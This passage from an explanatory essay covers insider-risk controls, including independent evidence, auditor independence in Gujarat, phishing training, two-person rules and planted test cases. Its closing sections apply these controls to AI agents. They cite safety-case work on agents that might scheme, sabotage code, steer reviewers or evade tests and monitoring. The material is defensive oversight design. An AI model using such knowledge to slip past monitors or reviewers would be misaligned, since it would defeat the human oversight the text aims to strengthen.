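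Engineers who design dangerous machinery begin with a similar list. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write software for robots working alongside people. They drafted a safety case for the agent, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe enough to use. The harms they list include dangerous code in the robots, payments for unauthorised computing power and altered contracts with suppliers.

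Part of their draft came from a real Google DeepMind safety case, and they were surprised that this part did not begin with such a list. It claimed that a model could not do severe harm by scheming without both stealth and an understanding of its own situation, but it did not go through the possible routes to harm to show that each one required both.

A list of single approvals would have missed Kerviel's fraud, because nobody had to approve a €49 billion bet. The list also needs totals, such as the total one clerk has sent to new suppliers this month. For software, Barrett and colleagues similarly propose that the company analyse all of an agent's past changes together to look for harmful behaviour that no single change contains. They admit that this control has no standard precedent, so nobody knows what detection rate to expect.

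Such a list goes out of date as people gain access. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which employees keep their old access rights when they move to a new role. A clerk who could only draft payments in January may be able to release them by June, and an AI agent gains new powers whenever someone connects it to another system. A company that updates the list only once a year will guard the wrong approvals for part of that year.

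### Get the evidence from someone else

For each approval on the list, the reviewer needs to independently verify at least one fact that matters, as the SEC's examiners could have done by writing to the share depository themselves.

This step usually weakens when the requester starts supplying the outside evidence. A manager who calls the number on a forged letter will reach the forger, so the number has to come from the original contract or another older record. A busy manager may also ask the clerk to make the call for her. The company's records will then show a completed check, even though it gave her no independent evidence.

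Barrett and colleagues apply the same rule to software. In their draft, an agent's descriptions, comments and tests don't count as evidence until someone has independently established the same facts. They also don't count a checking tool as an independent check if the agent helped build it, because the tool might share the agent's blind spots.

### Choose and pay reviewers independently

Outside evidence is of little use if the person collecting it would rather find nothing wrong. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the people under review no longer choose and pay their reviewers.

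From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required yearly environmental audits of factories with a high potential to pollute. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state regulator. But each factory hired and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

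The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random for a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. In the reformed system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew that these back-checks would happen but not when.

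In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000, while the average stayed at 45,000. Towards the end of that year, the colleges repeated readings at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors, so that the researchers could compare what auditors reported with what was actually there under both systems.

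| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors reported as just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that back-checks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% (first row) but did not end them. Auditors in the reformed system still reported far more dust readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) than the back-checks found in that range (second and third rows). A false reading there shows compliance without looking suspiciously clean.

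Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at factories under the reformed system than at their other factories. Better auditors joining the reformed system therefore cannot explain the result. The firms had the skill to measure pollution accurately, and did so more often when their income did not depend on pleasing the factory.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at reformed factories than at the others. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which the regulator punished most severely, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely high readings from factories under the old system account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of these readings, the effect shrank to between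 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think the readings were genuine.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, since back-checks alone would do little if factories could still hire whichever auditor was most lenient. Reported pollution at the reformed factories jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

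Factories in Gujarat could buy favourable reports from auditors without having to fool them, so the experiment does not measure how well the reform would protect an honest reviewer from a convincing liar. A back-check should help in either case, though, because a second measurement can expose a false reading whether the first auditor was dishonest, careless or deceived.

Offices have milder versions of the same conflict. A sales director whose bonus depends on closing deals may also approve the contracts, or the team that bought an AI agent may review the agent's work. The company can have another department appoint the reviewer, and make sure she earns the same whether she approves or refuses.

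Rules meant to keep reviewers independent can also go unenforced. Before the experiment, Gujarat already required auditors to renew their certificates every two years and could ban those who filed false reports. But the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them, so a false report was unlikely to have consequences. The reformed system lasted only two years, so it is unclear whether factories and auditors would eventually have found ways around it.

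### Why training does less

Companies also try to make their staff harder to fool. Many require annual security training and send employees simulated phishing emails, which imitate messages from criminals trying to steal passwords or install malicious software. An employee who clicks a link in one of these emails sees a page of advice.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested both kinds of training on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. They used ten different simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023. They randomly assigned each employee to one of four kinds of advice page, shown when the employee clicked, or to a control group that saw only an error message.

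Employees who had recently completed the annual course were no less likely to click. The advice pages reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish the training may be more careful anyway.

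UC San Diego's article about the trial has a slightly overstated title, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*. The trial found a small benefit, and it tested training as companies commonly deliver it, not the best possible training. According to *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), some studies found that employees clicked less after training, while others found no change or an increase. Ho and colleagues describe the largest earlier trial, in which Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that those who received training did worse than those who received none.

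The phishing trials and the Gujarat experiment measure different things, so they do not show that paying reviewers properly works forty times better than training them. An employee who clicks on a phishing link has usually made a mistake, while many of the auditors must have known that their readings were false. But the remedies also differ, because training works only if an employee recognises the trick when it arrives, whereas a back-check can catch a false reading that the first auditor was happy to sign.

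Reminders may work as well as training. In a later, smaller study by Lain and colleagues, which Ho and colleagues also describe, employees who received training did no better than those who received only emails warning of the consequences of failing again. Similarly, in the code review experiment, a detailed checklist added little to a simple request to focus on security. For a payment, the reminder could be one question on the approval screen, asking which number the manager rang and where she found it. If the question appears on all 1,000 requests, she will probably stop reading it, which is another reason to keep the list of serious approvals short.

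### Divide the work and change the reviewers

Separation of duties means that no one person can carry out a harmful action from start to finish. For instance, the clerk who adds a supplier to the system cannot also pay that supplier. A two-person rule requires two people to approve the same action. Under either rule, a dishonest insider has to deceive or recruit somebody else.

There is less experimental evidence for these rules than for the Gujarat reform. Barrett and colleagues require two people to review any change that affects the safety of RobotCorp's robots, and the engineer who instructed the agent cannot review its work. Nobody has yet run the trial that would provide the evidence they want for this rule.

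A two-person rule usually weakens when the second person starts copying the first. A company can reduce copying by hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has made her own. It can also give the two reviewers different evidence. One could ring the supplier while the other checks whether the goods reached the warehouse, so that a single forged letter cannot mislead them both.

The company can also test whether its reviewers are independent. If two reviewers each approve 30 of 100 planted bad requests and their mistakes are independent, they should both approve about nine of the same requests. If they both approve the same 25, the second reviewer is either copying the first or falling for the same things. Barrett and colleagues want RobotCorp to compare its automated checks in a similar way, because tools chosen for their variety may still miss the same faults.

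Rotation means changing the reviewer every so often, to prevent the familiarity that makes checking feel rude or unnecessary. A new reviewer hasn't been reassured by the insider's past good work and has no friendship to protect. She may also ask about an arrangement that her predecessor stopped noticing years ago.

In Gujarat, false reporting was common even though no audit firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Reports might have been even worse without the limit, so this doesn't prove that rotation is useless. But every new auditor still depended on the factory for the fee, and a new reviewer with the same incentives as the last one may well develop the same habits.

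Rotation weakens the rapport between reviewer and insider, but it also replaces a reviewer who knows the work with one who does not. Kerviel's last manager, for example, had to rely on the traders to explain their own work. A company that rotates reviewers therefore has to give each new one enough time and expertise to check the work without asking the insider how it is done, or the new reviewer will defer to the insider more than the old one did.

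### Give doubts somewhere to go

Someone other than the reviewer often notices that something is odd. Tips exposed far more of the frauds in the ACFE's collection than management review did, and the student who found malicious code in myNetwork had no formal role in the project. Martin and Mercer include reporting channels among the measures that apply to both human and AI insiders, but give no evidence of how well such channels work.

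A reporting channel fails if nothing happens after a report, as when the SEC received six serious complaints about Madoff. It also fails if the only response is to ask the suspect for an explanation. Each report should lead to a check of records the suspect does not control. If a warehouse worker says deliveries from one supplier never arrive, someone can compare the invoices with the delivery log without accusing anybody.

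A reporting channel that leads straight to accusations would harm many honest employees and soon discourage reports. Checking records does much less harm to an innocent employee. Staff are also more likely to report a small doubt if they know it will lead to an hour's work for someone rather than the end of a colleague's career.

Refusals should go into the same channel. When a manager turns down a strange request and tells no one else, the requester can try another manager. If the company records every refusal in one place, someone may notice that the same request has gone to five people.

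### Plant known bad cases

All these measures can weaken unnoticed, so a company needs to test them. In a seeded test of payments, someone outside the team writes realistic harmful requests and adds them to the normal queue. A hidden stop prevents any money from leaving, and the tester counts how many requests the reviewers approve.

If reviewers let through a fraction *p* of harmful requests and each decision is independent, the chance that they refuse all 59 planted requests is (1 − *p*)^59. At a pass rate of 5%, that is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, and it is lower at higher pass rates. If the reviewers do refuse all 59, the company can therefore be 95% confident that their pass rate is below about 5%.

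If reviewers approve two of 60 planted requests, the measured pass rate is 3.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 11.5%. If they approve five of 60 in the next test, the manager should not conclude that the review has got worse, because chance alone could easily explain the difference.

A small test can reveal a very bad review, but showing that a review is extremely good takes many more cases. To support the claim that fewer than 1% of planted cases would pass, a company needs to run about 300 of them without a miss, and for 0.1% it needs about 3,000. A company that needs more certainty than this will have to combine the review with other safeguards, such as a limit on how much any one approval can release.

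The planted cases should also be rare, since reviewers miss a larger share of bad cases when such cases seldom appear. At one planted case per hundred real requests, a test with 59 cases needs 5,900 real requests, which the finance team would handle in about six weeks. But serious requests arrive at only 15 a week, so a test on those alone would take more than seven years. If the company planted one serious case every week, the test would take a little over a year, but about one serious request in 16 would be fake. The reviewers would probably be more alert than usual, so the result would look better than their ordinary work.

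The difficulty of the cases can change the result just as much. In the UC San Diego trial, some emails fooled 1–2% of employees and others about 30%, a far bigger difference than training made. A security manager could get a good score by planting obvious fakes. Ho and colleagues therefore insist on comparing trained employees with an untrained group that receives the same emails. To compare one quarter with the next, a company needs planted cases of similar difficulty each time.

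A company can learn little about an employee from one good result. About 10% of employees fell for a typical email in the trial, but more than 56% clicked on at least one over the eight months. If every employee had an independent 10% chance of clicking each month, about 57% would click at least once in that time. The emails varied too much for this comparison to be exact, but clicking was clearly not confined to a few careless employees, so dismissing those who fail one test would not solve the problem.

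The tester also has to count the honest requests that reviewers refuse or delay, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score. The test becomes less useful if reviewers learn to recognise the planted cases, perhaps because the same person always writes them. Reviewers can safely know that tests happen, as long as they do not know when. In Gujarat, audit firms seemed to report more accurately at old-system factories after a recent back-check at one of them. This evidence is tentative, but it suggests that an occasional unannounced test can improve a review as well as measure it.

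### When the insider is an AI

Many of these steps apply to AI agents with little change. Martin and Mercer's comparison of security measures lists access controls, management oversight, automated monitoring and the investigation of leads for both humans and AIs. Checks before hiring carry over less well because an AI has no criminal record, but Martin and Mercer suggest that a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep records of wrongdoing by AI systems. They also call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" for both humans and AIs.

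A company should therefore not assume that controls designed for employees will work on an AI. Google DeepMind's safety case assumed that a company's existing oversight would work as well against an AI as against its staff. Barrett and colleagues copied this assumption into RobotCorp's case, then withdrew it because no measurement supported it. They replaced it with a number that RobotCorp would have to measure, the share of planted harmful changes that its checks catch without too many false alarms.

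RobotCorp would also have to repeat the measurement more often than it would for an employee, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent in an afternoon, and people rarely change that quickly. Under the draft safety case, any change to the model, its supporting software or its permissions suspends the agent's right to add code to the product until the agent passes the tests again. It may still propose changes in the meantime.

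Pistillo and colleagues similarly advise the US government to keep checking an AI model's reliability instead of judging it once, when an agency buys it. They recommend testing each model for harmful behaviour in the specific job it will do, monitoring it continuously so that the agency can block harmful actions promptly, and strengthening the controls over time in case a model evades both the tests and the monitoring. They also want agencies to define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model, and how staff will contain it, revoke its access and review the case.

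Deciding this in advance matters because the people who rely on an agent will have reasons to keep it running. Staff can suspend an agent more easily under a rule written last year than by arguing for it while 200 invoices are waiting to be paid. Barrett and colleagues would also test this step by triggering a real alarm and recording how long it takes to suspend the agent and whether staff can quarantine everything it wrote.

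A company can also use one AI to check another. Martin and Mercer suggest using models from different vendors, and compare this to relying on colleagues to notice when one of them starts behaving oddly. A second model has no friendship with the first and does not get tired of reading. But different vendors may train their models on similar material, so the models could miss the same things. The company can check for this as it tests for copying between human reviewers, by counting how many planted cases both models miss.

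These recommendations mostly concern the AI, not the people around it. None of the three from Pistillo and colleagues specifically mentions the employees who approve a model's requests. Barrett and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared RobotCorp's safety case with guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which Martin headed when it had an earlier name. The safety case covered sabotage but not the possibility that an AI might influence employees harmfully, make a dishonest employee more capable, or give an outsider access to the company's systems.

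People who picture an AI insider as a program acting alone will look for harmful code and strange payments, but they may not ask why an engineer has started requesting wider permissions for the agent, or who suggested dropping a safety test. Separation of duties should therefore cover changes to the checks, so that no one who works closely with an agent can loosen its controls alone.

RobotCorp's case does protect code reviewers from one kind of influence by having them first examine a change without the agent's explanation, so that they have to form their own view of what the code does. Barrett and colleagues point out that the agent can still steer a reviewer's attention through the short description that accompanies each change, and that the rule doesn't help a reviewer who would have missed the fault anyway. RobotCorp therefore also needs automated checks that the agent cannot alter.

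The proposed trial would show the agent's explanations to some reviewers and not to others. The researchers would count the faults each group catches and check whether reviewers catch fewer as they work through more changes. If the group without explanations caught many more, hiding the explanations would be a cheap defence against a persuasive agent. If both groups caught about the same number, hiding the explanations would achieve little, and a company would do better to spend its money on the automated checks or on giving reviewers fewer changes to read.
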